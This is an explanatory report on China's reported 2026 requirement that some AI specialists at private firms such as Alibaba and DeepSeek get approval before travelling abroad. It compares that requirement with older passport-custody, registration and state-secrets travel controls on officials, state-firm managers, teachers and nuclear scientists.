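# Precedents for China's 2026 travel curbs on AI staff

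## The 2026 curbs and the ways China can stop a citizen from leaving

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that China had begun to require some artificial intelligence (AI) specialists at private companies to get official approval before travelling abroad. The report named two employers, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group Alibaba and the AI start-up DeepSeek. The Chinese state has controlled foreign travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned firms for much longer, but those controls had mostly not covered private firms. Nearly everything outsiders know about the new requirement comes from the May report and a follow-up that Bloomberg published on 28 September 2026, and both rely on anonymous sources.

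### What Bloomberg reported in May

The Indian news site ThePrint republished the full text of Bloomberg's May article as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). Its opening matches word for word the opening of the version on Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

According to Bloomberg's sources, government agencies had started to require some people who do advanced AI work to get approval from "relevant authorities" before going abroad. The requirement applies to those the agencies consider strategically important to the country. The agencies had already informed some start-up founders, researchers and executives of the requirement.

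The way the agencies choose people is perhaps the most unusual part of the curbs. In state-owned firms, travel controls usually come with the post, so anyone who becomes a senior executive is subject to them. Bloomberg's sources described something closer to individual selection, in which the authorities add people to a list after judging how critical each one is to the country, not by seniority or employer alone. A researcher of modest rank could therefore be on the list while a better-paid manager at the same company is not. The control might also stay with a person who changes jobs, though Bloomberg did not report on that.

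Bloomberg could not establish how widely the curbs would affect staff across the industry, what level of seniority the authorities had in mind, or which roles they might add later. Its article did not give the number of people affected, name the body that grants approval, cite a published rule, or describe a penalty for travelling without permission. The May curbs are therefore a reported practice, and any statement about their legal form is inference.

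No official source has filled these gaps. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees much of the technology sector, did not respond to a faxed request for comment, and representatives of Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026), a Reuters summary published the same day as Bloomberg's story, said Reuters could not immediately verify it. Much of the other coverage repeats Bloomberg's account and so does not independently confirm it. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), an item in a *Fortune* newsletter, also notes that passport holds on academics, public employees and state-firm executives go back years, while the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private business are recent.

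Bloomberg's sources said that some AI engineers at private companies had for some time been required to report their travel plans to the authorities, though they did not necessarily need permission. Under the 2026 curbs, those engineers had to ask for permission to travel.

The timing suggested a connection to Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. The American company Meta had acquired Manus for $2 billion, and in April 2026 Beijing demanded that Meta unwind the deal. The Financial Times had reported that the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while they investigated the acquisition. Bloomberg's sources said the plan to restrict AI staff was not necessarily connected with the affair, although preventing technology leaks remained a central policy aim. Unlike the co-founders, who were barred from leaving during an investigation, the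 people in the May report have to request permission before each trip, and nobody has accused them of anything.

### The claim that AI staff must surrender their passports

Some accounts go further than Bloomberg did. On the day of the May report, the technology site The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, wrote in *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* that companies were asking top engineers and researchers to hand their passports to their employers. Two days later, KOCPC's *China Expands AI Talent Exit Controls* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, said that some senior executives and researchers had to give their passports to the company for safekeeping.

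Bloomberg's article does not contain that claim. It mentions passports once, in a sentence about state-owned enterprises holding those of their senior executives and Communist Party officials. Its discussion of private AI staff mentions only approval.

A likely origin is an older episode at DeepSeek, whose staff reportedly began to surrender their passports in March 2025. The Next Web describes that case and treats the 2026 curbs as its extension to other firms, but wrongly dates it to "earlier this year". The site's own account places the episode in the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model and links it to a Wall Street Journal report on travel to the United States, which GZERO Media (2025) summarised on 4 March 2025. The Next Web seems to have merged the two stories, and KOCPC either did the same or repeated the result. Bloomberg's text also lacks The Next Web's reference to "several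 thousand researchers".

The May report is not evidence that other private AI firms hold their employees' passports, and the accounts that cite it for this claim cite no other source. Some firms may still do so, since a company that must make sure its staff have permission to travel has an obvious reason to keep their passports.

### The extension to families in September

In a follow-up on 28 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, whose work the state regards as critical to national security, now needed official approval to leave China, even for a short trip. 黃 (2026) summarised the report in detail for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*. According to this summary, government departments had recently begun to explain wider restrictions to those affected, including well-known start-up founders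 and the heads of companies in strategic fields such as AI.

Headlines tended to omit the report's caveats. The measures are not a general ban on travel by the listed people or their families. It was unclear whether the rule covered the relatives of every restricted specialist or only some. 黃 noted that no evidence showed the Manus affair had directly caused the curbs.

InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) gives longer extracts in Ukrainian translation. In them, the central claim rests on two sources, who told Bloomberg that agencies had already informed several specialists that their relatives' trips needed clearance. The sources also expected Beijing to lengthen the list over time. The May article said only that the agencies had "begun", but the extracts date the original curbs to the start of 2026. If that date is right, the practice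 was some months old when Bloomberg first described it.

Controls on relatives also predate September. 헤럴드경제, a Korean business daily, reported in *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (2026) that China had already applied travel restrictions to people who handle key technologies and to their families. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, wrote more cautiously that the older controls on researchers, nuclear scientists and state executives reach family members in some cases. 吳 also relayed speculation, not attributed to any named person, that the real purpose is to stop whole households from fleeing. That motive is plausible, since a specialist whose spouse and children remain in China has a strong reason to return. Bloomberg's sources gave a different motive, the fear that know-how and sensitive information would flow to the United States.

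*中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), from the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報), includes its own reporting. An executive at a well-known mainland AI chip company told the newspaper that the company had for several years restricted travel by its secret-related personnel, the legal category for people whose posts give them access to state secrets. These staff, including the executive, needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. The executive's family, however, had so far felt no effect, and the children of such staff could still apply to study abroad in the normal way.

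This account comes from one unnamed person at one unnamed company, and the newspaper did not say whether the company was private or state-owned. But it is consistent with Bloomberg's caution that the family rule may not cover everyone. It also suggests that the secrecy rules restricted travel for part of the AI industry well before 2026. If so, the 2026 curbs are new in that they extend to people those rules did not cover.

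### The position of ordinary travellers

Most Chinese citizens never encounter any of these controls. A person with a valid passport can normally book a trip and leave without asking an employer or an official. China logged a record of more than 697 million exits and entries in 2025, according to Guo Yongliang, a professor at the China People's Police University, cited in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026). The figure counts crossings in both directions by people of every nationality, so the number of Chinese citizens who went abroad is far smaller, but it gives a sense of how much traffic crosses the border without special permission.

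The Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, sets out the circumstances in which a citizen may not leave China and allows everyone else to go. The exceptions are broad, though, and spread across several laws. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *China*, a research paper for officials who decide asylum claims, cites a count by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders of at least 14 Chinese laws that provide for exit bans. It also quotes the legal scholar Lili Song, who divides exit control into three mechanisms: restricting access to passports, prohibiting certain passport holders from leaving, and making unauthorised exit a crime.

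Song's list does not include an employer's permission as a separate mechanism. This is understandable because the list describes how the state regulates exit, while employers usually enforce their approval requirements through workplace discipline. But for the groups covered by the older controls, and now for some AI staff, the employer's permission is the first control they encounter.

### Five controls that news reports often confuse

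Reports on AI staff use words such as "ban", "curb" and "restriction" almost interchangeably, but the controls these words describe place very different requirements on travellers.

| Control | What it means | Effect at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | Officials tell people to avoid a destination, without a formal ban | None |
| Travel report | The person must tell the authorities about a trip but does not need their permission | None, if the person has a valid passport |
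| Prior approval | The person must get permission from an employer or a government body before each trip | None by itself; officers act only if they have separate grounds |
| Passport custody | An employer or government office holds the passport and releases it only for approved trips | The person has no passport to show |
| Exit ban | A competent authority decides that the person may not leave China | Border officers refuse departure |

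The March 2025 warnings are a clear case of travel advice. Officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States but, as GZERO Media reported, imposed no official ban. Under the exit and entry regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026, authorities may also discourage the general public from traveling to places with the highest safety warning.

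Several controls can apply to the same person. A manager may have to ask for approval to travel, hand back the passport after each trip, and later face an exit ban because of an investigation. Writers cause confusion when they take one control as proof of another. The Next Web, for instance, called the surrender of passports "in practice, an exit ban". The result may feel the same to an engineer whose employer will not return the passport, but the employer has made that decision, and border officers may not know about it.

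Under China's Passport Law, authorities can refuse to issue a passport or seize one already issued. Article 13 requires the issuing authority to refuse several classes of applicant, including criminal suspects and anyone the competent department of the State Council (China's cabinet) believes will undermine national security or cause major losses to the state. Article 15 allows courts, prosecutors, police, state security organs and supervisory authorities to seize the passports of parties to a case when necessary for handling it. If someone refuses to hand over a passport, these bodies can ask the issuing authority to declare it invalid.

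Employers are not among the bodies listed in Article 15, so a company that keeps its engineers' passports is not carrying out a seizure under that article. Its power must come from a personnel rule, a secrecy obligation, a contract, or the employee's wish to keep the job. Even state bodies go beyond the text in practice. A human rights lawyer told the Canadian board's researchers that most people whose passports the authorities took were not parties to any pending case.

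### A missed approval and an exit ban

If a researcher on the AI list books a flight to Singapore without asking for approval, what happens next depends on which controls apply. A prior-approval rule and an exit ban differ here in three ways.

An exit ban requires a decision by an authority with the power to impose one. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law covers, among others, people serving a criminal sentence, suspects and defendants in criminal cases, and people whom a court has barred from leaving because of an unsettled civil case. Other laws add further grounds. The Supervision Law, for example, lets anti-corruption investigators restrict a person's exit with approval at provincial level or above. The duty to get prior approval, by contrast, comes from employment rules or a secrecy obligation and requires no such decision. Bloomberg identified no published basis for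 imposing this duty on AI staff at private firms. A researcher who leaves without asking has broken an instruction but was not necessarily legally barred from leaving China.

Approval requirements and exit bans are also enforced differently. The employer or agency that grants approval also detects travel without it, often after the person has left. It can reprimand the person, block a promotion or refuse the next request. The border inspection service enforces exit bans by stopping people at passport control. Under Article 65 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, the authority that decides on a ban must notify border inspection, and must notify it again when it cancels the ban.

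An airport officer has no ground to stop a researcher with a valid passport unless someone has supplied one. If nobody has passed on the researcher's name, the researcher will probably board the plane and face the consequences on return. If the employer holds the passport, the researcher does not get as far as the officer's desk. If an exit ban is in force, the officer stops the researcher even with a valid passport, so the authorities rarely need to take the passports of people they have banned. The lawyer in the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada paper said that putting a person on a travel ban list is more common in practice than taking their passport, since no one on the list can legally leave anyway. Australia's foreign ministry, which the same paper cites, judged departure under an exit ban "very unlikely, probably impossible", given facial recognition and biometric checks at air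 and sea ports.

One case in the paper fits poorly with that judgement. Beijing police told a rights activist that they would return his passport when his bail ended, then refused because his name was on an exit ban list. He later obtained a new passport by reporting the old one lost, and left the country in 2021. It is unclear whether the ban was still in force by then, but the case does show that taking away a passport is a weaker barrier than it looks if the issuing office will replace it.

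For state employees, the two systems are linked by registration. The employer puts a person's name on a list held by the exit-entry authorities, and an application for a passport or a trip then triggers a check with the employer. A missing approval can therefore be discovered before departure. Bloomberg did not report that AI staff at private firms are on such a list. Government agencies could probably add them without difficulty, since they already keep the names of the people they have selected, but there is no evidence that they have done so.

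The regulation of September 2026 does not turn prior approval into an exit ban either. 吳 presents it as a legal basis for tighter control, reading it to mean that authorities may stop people who could endanger industrial or technological security. The official summary from the Shanghai Municipal Government is narrower, requiring that the person has violated export control or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten that security. An engineer who has broken no such rule is not covered merely for being valuable, and an engineer's spouse has even less connection to the clause. Relatives can face exit bans in other circumstances. The Australian ministry says this might happen to relatives of someone under investigation, in financial as well as political cases. By contrast, the authorities have told the spouses and children in Bloomberg's September report that they must ask before they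 travel.

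## Registration and passport custody for officials and managers of state-owned firms

There is far better evidence for the travel controls in China's state sector than for the 2026 curbs on AI staff. The national registration rules date from 2003, and many state employers now also keep the passports of registered staff. A number of universities, hospitals and research institutes, which are also state bodies, have posted their own versions of the rules online. These include details of how the controls work that press accounts of state-owned firms tend to leave out.

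### The 2003 rules

Until the early 2000s, Chinese citizens who wanted to go abroad privately had to involve their employers. Under the 1986 rules on citizens' exit and entry, which the government revised in 1994, applicants went to the local police with their household register, a form, proof of the trip's purpose, and their work unit's opinion on whether they should go. The police had 30 days to decide, or 60 in remote areas, and anyone they refused could appeal to a higher police office.

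In a February 2025 report on passport restrictions, Human Rights Watch says the Ministry of Public Security began issuing passports "on demand" in late 2002. The policy reached Beijing on 1 September 2003. Residents there could then get a passport in ten days with an identity card and residence papers, and no longer needed written permission from their work unit, according to China Daily's *Passport application now easier* (2003). The old requirement had troubled people who did not want their employers to know their plans or who expected a refusal.

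A limited group of state personnel still needed their employer's permission when the rest of the population stopped needing it. The Provisional Regulations on Strengthening the Management of State Personnel's Private Trips Abroad, issued in 2003, set separate rules for them. Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine cites these regulations by name and number in its own 2019 rules. Zhejiang province issued measures to apply the national rules by the end of 2003, and Shanghai had already set up its own registration scheme in 2002.

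The policy predates the 2003 rules. South China Morning Post's *China’s expanding travel curbs are cutting off more state workers* (2024) traces it to a vague 1999 rule that called on local governments to tighten control of private trips by officials above director level. The effort accelerated in 2014, when the Communist Party's Central Organisation Department, which manages senior appointments, issued a notice on supervising officials' travel more closely. By then the curbs also covered important state-owned financial institutions and the leaders of state-owned firms and universities. In 2015 the department and the Ministry of Public Security began a campaign against private passports that officials had obtained or kept in breach of the rules.

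Employers still build on those two notices. The Shanghai medical school wrote its rules around a twenty-character slogan about registering everyone who should be registered, checking everyone who should be checked, collecting every document that should be collected, and punishing and preventing every violation.

All of this concerns private trips on ordinary passports. China issues a different passport for official trips, and its foreign ministry explains on its consular website that the employer or a body above it keeps that passport between trips so that the holder can use it only for state business. Custody of ordinary passports treats a document that people obtained for themselves in much the same way.

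### Who goes on the list and who holds the passport

The 2019 rules of the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, a state research institute, contain a fairly typical list of who is registered. The academy registers serving officials of division rank (roughly the rank of a county head) and above, the heads of companies it controls, and retired officials of bureau rank, which is one step higher. It also registers secret-related personnel, whose grades and restrictions are set under the law on state secrets, and anyone else whose work involves national security, the security of state assets or confidential industry information.

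Other employers also register lower-ranking staff. The hospitals attached to the Shanghai medical school list the heads of their finance, personnel, assets, audit and research departments, whatever their rank. By 2016, Hangzhou Normal University was registering its senior professional staff, including everyone with an associate professor's title or above, along with people whom the government had chosen for talent programmes or given special allowances. The university could also add anyone else it thought necessary. A Wenzhou eye hospital, part of Wenzhou Medical University, used nearly the same categories of professional staff in 2021. In Zhejiang, at least, the authorities had therefore for years registered some people because of their expertise and not because they managed anyone.

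The employer compiles the list and sends it to the police. Its Party organisation department usually does this for managers, and its personnel office for everyone else. NingboTech University requires both offices to send names to the police exit-entry department at regular intervals and to report any changes. At Shanghai University of Electric Power, a designated member of staff handles the list under confidentiality rules and answers for mistakes. At Southeast University in Nanjing, by contrast, the organisation department keeps the passports and reviews the list, while the campus security office sends the names to the police and vets people who apply for travel documents.

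The same offices normally hold a registered person's ordinary passport and the separate permits that mainland residents need for Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so the person cannot make even a weekend trip to Hong Kong without asking for them.

Registration, passport custody and prior approval usually apply together, but an employer can apply them separately. NingboTech may leave some managers off its registration list if they are foreign nationals or if the university does not hold their personnel files. Those managers keep their passports but still need approval for each private trip. Zhejiang Normal University's April 2026 rules require almost all staff to get approval before a private trip, but the university registers only some of them.

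### One manager's request for a holiday

Zhao Min, an invented example, works for a large state-owned machinery maker in Zhejiang, which promotes her to deputy head of procurement. She has a passport, and her sister lives in Toronto. The steps below combine the rules of several state employers with cases reported by journalists, and a real firm might add or drop some steps.

The promotion makes Zhao a mid-level manager, so the firm's organisation department adds her to the list it sends to the police and tells her to hand in her passport and permits. Changzhou University's June 2025 rules give new appointees 15 working days to do this and forbid officials to keep their own documents. The university records each time an official hands in, collects, uses or returns a document.

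If Zhao had no passport, she would first need the firm's approval to apply for one, which it could refuse. Radio Free Asia's *EXPLAINED*, from October 2024, quotes the wife of a senior executive at a state-owned firm in the north-eastern province of Jilin. She said her husband had moved to a less demanding post and no longer led anything, but he had not retired, "so they won't let him have a passport".

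The following spring, Zhao asks permission to spend ten days in Toronto visiting a relative. She fills in a form with every detail of the trip. She may also have to attach an invitation letter, which one central government agency requires from staff visiting relatives, according to the South China Morning Post.

Who decides on Zhao's request depends on who controls her appointment. At Shanghai University of Electric Power, the university's organisation department is responsible for mid-level managers, while the organisation department of the city's Party committee is responsible for the most senior ones. By the same logic, Zhao's firm would decide on her request, and a body above the firm would decide on its chief executive's. The South China Morning Post also found that employers make the final decision, and that some are much stricter than others.

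A state-owned firm may refuse a manager's request to travel for many reasons. She may have used up her allowance, since the surveying academy in principle lets registered staff make one private trip a year. If she holds one of the most sensitive secret-related posts, an employer like the academy will generally refuse whatever the purpose of the trip. Or the person who has to sign may not want to be the first to approve such a trip. An official in a south-eastern province told the South China Morning Post that her employer refused to let her attend her son's graduation at Oxford because nobody had approved a request of that kind before. She had already bought the tickets. Her later request to visit him in Hong Kong also failed.

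Even if Zhao's firm says yes, it still has to release the passport, and approval does not guarantee that. A mid-level official at a local government investment fund in Hunan province told the Financial Times that he had collected approvals from nine departments for a holiday and still could not get his passport back, and that nobody would tell him what was missing. Firstpost's *Why China is asking school teachers to hand in their passports* (2024) retells his case.

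Once she has the passport and the approval, Zhao should pass through the airport like any other traveller. The list matters more there if she tries to leave without approval, for example on a passport she never declared. According to the South China Morning Post, employers tell the police and border authorities about changes to the list so that the authorities can monitor unauthorised exits. An August 2025 New York Times article, which Deccan Herald republished as *No passports, no study abroad*, says the purpose is to prevent such exits. Zhao would be able to board the plane if officers only monitored exits, but if they prevented them, she would be turned back without the formal decision that an exit ban requires. Neither article describes a case in which officers stopped a registered traveller only because approval was missing.

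She could not easily get around the firm by reporting her passport lost, as the Beijing activist in the Canadian research paper did. At Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics, registered staff must fill in an approval form to get a first passport, to replace one, or to take a document out for a trip. The police have their names, so they would probably notice an application made without the employer's consent.

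While abroad, Zhao must keep to the route she declared if she belongs to the Party. The Party revised its disciplinary regulations in 2023 to make it an offence to quietly change the itinerary of a private trip after approval. When she gets home, she must hand back her passport, and a traveller who fails to do so within a week could face a five-year travel ban, according to the New York Times.

Schoolteachers in Ouhai, a district of Wenzhou, face similar penalties. Under a notice the district education bureau published in March 2024, a teacher who refuses to hand over a passport or travels without permission receives "criticism and education" or, in a serious case, a referral to the anti-corruption authority. The teacher also loses the right to travel for two to five years. An education bureau has no obvious power to order an exit ban, so it more likely enforces this period, which journalists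 call a ban, by keeping the passport and refusing every request.

### Reporting on relatives abroad

Officials and managers also have to tell the Party about their families' moves. The main duty comes from the rules on leading officials' reports of personal matters, issued in this form in 2010 and since revised. The 2010 version covers officials of deputy division rank and above. In large state-owned firms it extends to mid-level managers such as Zhao, but in medium-sized ones it covers only the leadership team.

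These officials and managers must report whether they hold private travel documents and what private trips they have made. They must also report the jobs of their spouse and children, whether a spouse or child has moved abroad, and whether a child has married a foreigner or a resident of Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. This rule only requires them to report trips, because a separate approval system decides whether they may go. It does not require the spouse or child to ask for permission, unlike the September 2026 family rule, which requires this of relatives of some AI and chip executives.

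Reuters found that around the end of 2022, local authorities, employers, the Communist Youth League and a political advisory body also sent questionnaires to people outside the leadership, asking about relatives with foreign nationality or permanent residence abroad. These questions would cover Zhao's sister, whom the 2010 rules do not mention. The evidence is one document and the accounts of four people, none of whom had seen such a request before. Reuters could not fully establish what the authorities did with the answers.

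The New York Times reported in 2025 that a candidate for a police job in Shanghai can be ineligible because a spouse or close relative has moved abroad.

### Corruption, secrets and foreign influence

Beijing introduced the earliest controls to stop senior officials from fleeing with embezzled money or defecting, which is the reason the South China Morning Post gives for the 1999 rule. The big expansion of 2014 and 2015 also fits this purpose, because it came during President Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign. The surveying academy cites a notice from the Party's disciplinary body among the grounds for its rules, and the Shanghai medical school's choice of finance and assets managers makes sense if the worry is theft. According to Human Rights Watch, Chinese authorities say they hold passports to prevent graft and the leaking of state secrets.

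The lists of people covered are the strongest evidence that these controls are meant to protect secrets. Every institution mentioned so far that lists its categories in detail includes secret-related personnel or people whose work touches national security. Southeast University gives them a secrecy lesson before they travel. State security agencies have also publicised many cases in which, by their account, foreign agents compromised state employees during trips abroad. Because the agencies choose which cases to publish, the cases are better evidence of what the authorities fear than of how often such compromises happen.

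Employers apply the secrecy label broadly, however. A woman in an entry-level sales job at a state-owned bank in Nanjing had to hand in her passport when she joined in 2023. After she resigned the following March, she had to wait six months for a "de-secrecy process" to get it back. The wait resembles the secrecy period for people who leave secret-related posts, although a junior salesperson is unlikely to have held state secrets.

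The concern with foreign influence is clearest in what employers tell travellers before a trip and ask them afterwards. Ouhai's teachers must avoid the banned Falun Gong spiritual movement and other "hostile foreign forces". The Inner Mongolia University of Technology told its staff not to give interviews or meet outside parties abroad without authorisation, and to report encounters with "anti-China forces" to a Chinese embassy.

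Xiamen University has put online a sample of the form it uses to debrief people after private trips. The sample is for a fictional student and Party member who has no access to secrets and spent ten days in the United States as a tourist. Its 30 questions include whether the trip matched the approved dates and destination, whether anyone from the embassy telephoned, whether the visa officer raised sensitive topics, and whether the traveller grew close to any foreigners, accepted expensive gifts or noticed signs of bugging. A few questions, such as those on unusual spending and visits to gambling venues, could help detect corruption, but most are about foreign intelligence services.

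Outside experts read the policy in a similar way. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Reuters that keeping government employees at home could give foreign spies fewer opportunities, and that Xi's wish to "look inward for ideas" also played a part. Katja Drinhausen of the Berlin think tank Merics told the South China Morning Post that the leadership feared what people might say or hear abroad. Wang Zhi'an, a former state television anchor who now works in Japan, thought officials who saw other countries might begin to question the Party's rule. These are informed guesses about motive, and the reporting includes no official acknowledgement of the last one.

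Some people inside the system suspect the authorities are simply worried about emigration. The Jilin executive's wife told Radio Free Asia that they feared people would leave for good and take their money with them. The activist He Peirong, a former teacher, thought the rules for schools were aimed at parents who send a child abroad to study as the first step in moving the whole family.

None of this explains very well why a village official or a nurse should need permission. Dongshu Liu, who studies China's civil service at City University of Hong Kong, told the New York Times that many of the restrictions probably do not come from a clear central order. In his view, mid-level officials know that Beijing is watching them more closely and that anything foreign looks risky, so they cut off possible sources of trouble in advance. This would explain the differences between neighbouring employers,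 which a single national policy would not.

### From senior ranks to ordinary staff

In 2011 a junior official in one of China's central finance ministries could still take his bride to Hawaii for two weeks. His later promotions made such trips impossible, according to the South China Morning Post, which calls him Matthew. Travel controls have since spread to people in jobs more junior than the one he held in 2011.

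Teachers were among the first affected. In October 2018, Radio Free Asia's *China Curbs Teachers' Overseas Travel, Recalls Passports 'Nationwide'* reported that teachers in Xiamen and in Tai'an, Shandong province, had been ordered to surrender their passports. Staff at a kindergarten in Inner Mongolia learned at a meeting that they could not leave the country without official approval. Schools in Xinjiang and Tibet had had similar bans for several years.

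Reuters gave the first broad account of the change in October 2023. The Japan Times (2023) carried the report, and Asia Financial's *China Imposing Foreign Travel Limits on Bankers, State Workers* has a fuller text. Of the more than a dozen people Reuters interviewed, ten current and former employees of the civil service, state-owned firms and other public bodies said that employers had widened the curbs since 2021, and that COVID-19 was not the reason. They described outright bans, tighter limits on the number and length of trips, heavier approval procedures and confidentiality training before departure.

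Reuters also found eight public notices from eight government bodies, including the national pension fund, that showed stricter management of personal trips. The notices did not set out every change, but they independently confirm that the tightening was official policy in several places, which the anonymous accounts alone could not.

Two of the employees, both at China Construction Bank, learned of an annual limit on private trips only when they asked for time off in early 2023. One had worked there for almost twenty years without encountering such a rule. An employee of a mutual fund with state connections said the fund had recently extended its restrictions to new staff in Hong Kong and Singapore. Neither the State Council Information Office, which handles press questions for the government, nor any of the employers or agencies in the story replied to Reuters.

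In October 2024 the Financial Times reported that the system, which local officials call "personal travel abroad management", had reached ordinary staff in schools, universities, local governments and state-owned firms. Asia Business Daily's *Students influenced by Western ideology... China orders teachers to undergo passport checks* reports that the Financial Times found at least six local education offices, in Hubei, Anhui, Sichuan, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Henan, that had demanded teachers' passports that year. According to Firstpost's summary, teachers in Sichuan, Anhui and Hubei spoke to the Financial Times directly. For the other three provinces it mentions only complaints on social media, so the evidence there may be thinner.

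Firstpost's version has at least six direct sources, including one teacher from each of those three provinces, the Nanjing salesperson and the Hunan official. A primary school teacher in Sichuan said all teachers and public employees in her city had received the order, and that she did not expect the education bureau to approve any trip she requested.

The remaining source is a 76-year-old man who had retired from a state-owned aircraft maker more than ten years earlier. In 2024 his former employer took back his passport for "security reasons" and barred him from visiting his family abroad. He said he had no access to sensitive information and that the company had no reason to keep him from his grandson. Firstpost credits his words to Reuters, but they cannot come from the 2023 Reuters report because the company took his passport in 2024. They more likely come from the Financial Times.

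His case does not clearly fit the published rules. The surveying academy's rules cover retired officials of bureau rank and other retirees still in a post-employment secrecy period, and he did not claim to be either. If his account is accurate, the company applied a control to him that had not been in force for most of his retirement. That is an uncomfortable precedent for engineers in sensitive industries, because their former employers may still be able to restrict their travel long after they leave. However, the only evidence is his own account, and the company's side is missing.

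China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the reports, telling the Financial Times that it was not aware of the situation and referring the newspaper to the relevant authorities. The registration system is run by the Party's organisation departments, the police and employers, not by the foreign ministry.

The limits on private trips vary a great deal from one employer to the next, as does the quality of the evidence for them.

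| Employer and staff | Limit on private trips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, registered staff | In principle one a year | Employer's rules, 2019 |
| Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, other staff | In principle two a year | Employer's rules, 2019 |
| Branch of Wenzhou's environment bureau | One a year, of up to a month | Published rules, 2022, cited by Reuters |
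| China Construction Bank, lower-level staff in Beijing and Shanghai | One a year, of up to 12 days | Two bankers, cited by Reuters |
| China Development Bank, one large branch | None in 2023 | One employee, cited by Reuters |
| Schools in Ouhai, Wenzhou | Generally one a year, of under 20 days | Published notice, 2024, cited by Firstpost |

The academy allows up to three trips a year for staff with special family reasons, such as a spouse the state has posted abroad. Reluctance to apply may restrict most registered people more than the official limits do. Sources told the South China Morning Post that many colleagues were too discouraged to apply.

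Nobody has published the number of people under these controls. Reuters mentions 7 million civil servants, a count from 2015, and 70 million workers in state firms. The South China Morning Post gives 167 million people in non-private urban workplaces. These figures cover the groups from which employers draw their lists, not just the people listed. The share is known for one place, Mangya, a remote county-level area in Qinghai province. It promised in April 2024 that its officials, who number more than 1,000 and make up over 5 per cent of its population, would not hold their own travel documents.

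Passport controls have also extended beyond officials and wholly state-owned firms. In the spring of 2024 a prominent media group in southern China, owned partly by the state and partly by private investors, began confiscating the passports of all its journalists, according to people who spoke to the South China Morning Post. A residential district in Hangzhou, a centre of the technology industry, had applied similar checks in 2022 to contractors who were not civil servants. Radio Free Asia's *China slaps travel restrictions on teachers, banking sector staff* (2024) reported that a notice of April 2023 ordered the computer science faculty at Wuhan University to hand over any new passport within seven days "for safekeeping". Some people with skills close to those of private AI engineers were therefore subject to passport custody well before 2026 because they worked for the state.

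### The controls in 2025 and 2026

For an article in August 2025, The New York Times interviewed seven public employees, including a nurse, a music teacher and a literature professor, and all seven confirmed restrictions on travel. Tina Liu, who teaches literature at a primary school in southern China, found a clause in her contract that allowed the school to dismiss her for travelling abroad without permission. Staff were then told in their group chat that they could not take any foreign holidays for the time being. The music teacher, in Hebei province, asked to go to Malaysia, where her sister was about to study, and the head of her school refused.

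Local notices from the same period apply even to low-level officials. Full-time officials in six fishing villages near the city of Zhoushan had to surrender their documents. A public health agency in Jiangxi province told staff to report every foreign trip they had made since 2018. Some cities make retired staff wait two years before they can reclaim their passports.

Enforcement remains uneven. The nurse, at a hospital in Zhejiang, would need four layers of approval to travel, yet nurses at other hospitals in her city still had their passports. Many of the people the newspaper interviewed had received their instructions only by word of mouth. The practice may therefore be more common than the local rules available online suggest, and those rules don't show how strictly each employer applies them. All of the government workers in the article said they would not resign over losing their passports.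 The nurse, who earned about $27,000 a year, far above her city's average, thought the job was worth the restrictions.

Institutions were still issuing new registration rules in 2026. In June, the month after Bloomberg's first report on AI staff, Zhejiang Wanli University issued rules that place on the list all staff with the title of associate professor or above, as well as people who have left secret-related posts but are still in their post-employment secrecy period. The rules cite a registration rule that the Ningbo police and other city departments issued in 2013.

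## State secrets and the travel of nuclear scientists

State employers register staff with access to state secrets the same way they register managers, but a national law also directly restricts the travel of people with such access. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), or State Secrets Law, dates from 1988, and the current version took effect on 1 May 2024. The State Council's revised implementing regulations, which set out the procedures, followed on 1 September. Bloomberg named nuclear scientists among the precedents for the curbs on AI staff, and this law is the most likely basis for controlling the scientists' travel.

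### How a post becomes secret-related

Officials first classify information, and the law then covers people only if their posts give them access to it. Article 2 defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that officials have designated through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows the same definition in the 2010 version. Article 13 lists the fields that can contain state secrets, including defence, the economy, and science and technology. Article 14 sets three levels according to the damage a leak would do: harm for "confidential" information, serious harm for "secret" information, and extremely serious harm for "top secret" information.

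An organisation that holds such information must then decide which posts involve it. Article 50 of the regulations requires its personnel department to vet candidates before they start, with help from the police or state security if necessary, and to review them periodically afterwards. The organisation may not appoint anyone who fails the vetting. The 2018 rules on secret-related personnel at Nanchang Hangkong University, an aviation university, extend the vetting to political views, social connections and contacts with foreign organisations. The university rejects candidates with permanent residence abroad.

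Article 43 of the State Secrets Law divides secret-related personnel into core, important and general grades but does not define the boundaries between them. The Nanchang rules match each grade to a level of secret. The best figures for the length of the post-employment secrecy period are in law professor Xie Decheng's *涉密型雇员流动的法律规制* (2021), an article on the rules for job changes by employees with access to secrets.

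| Grade | Level of secrets, in the Nanchang rules | Period after leaving, according to Xie |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Top secret | 2 to 3 years |
| Important | Secret | 1 to 2 years |
| General | Confidential | 6 months |

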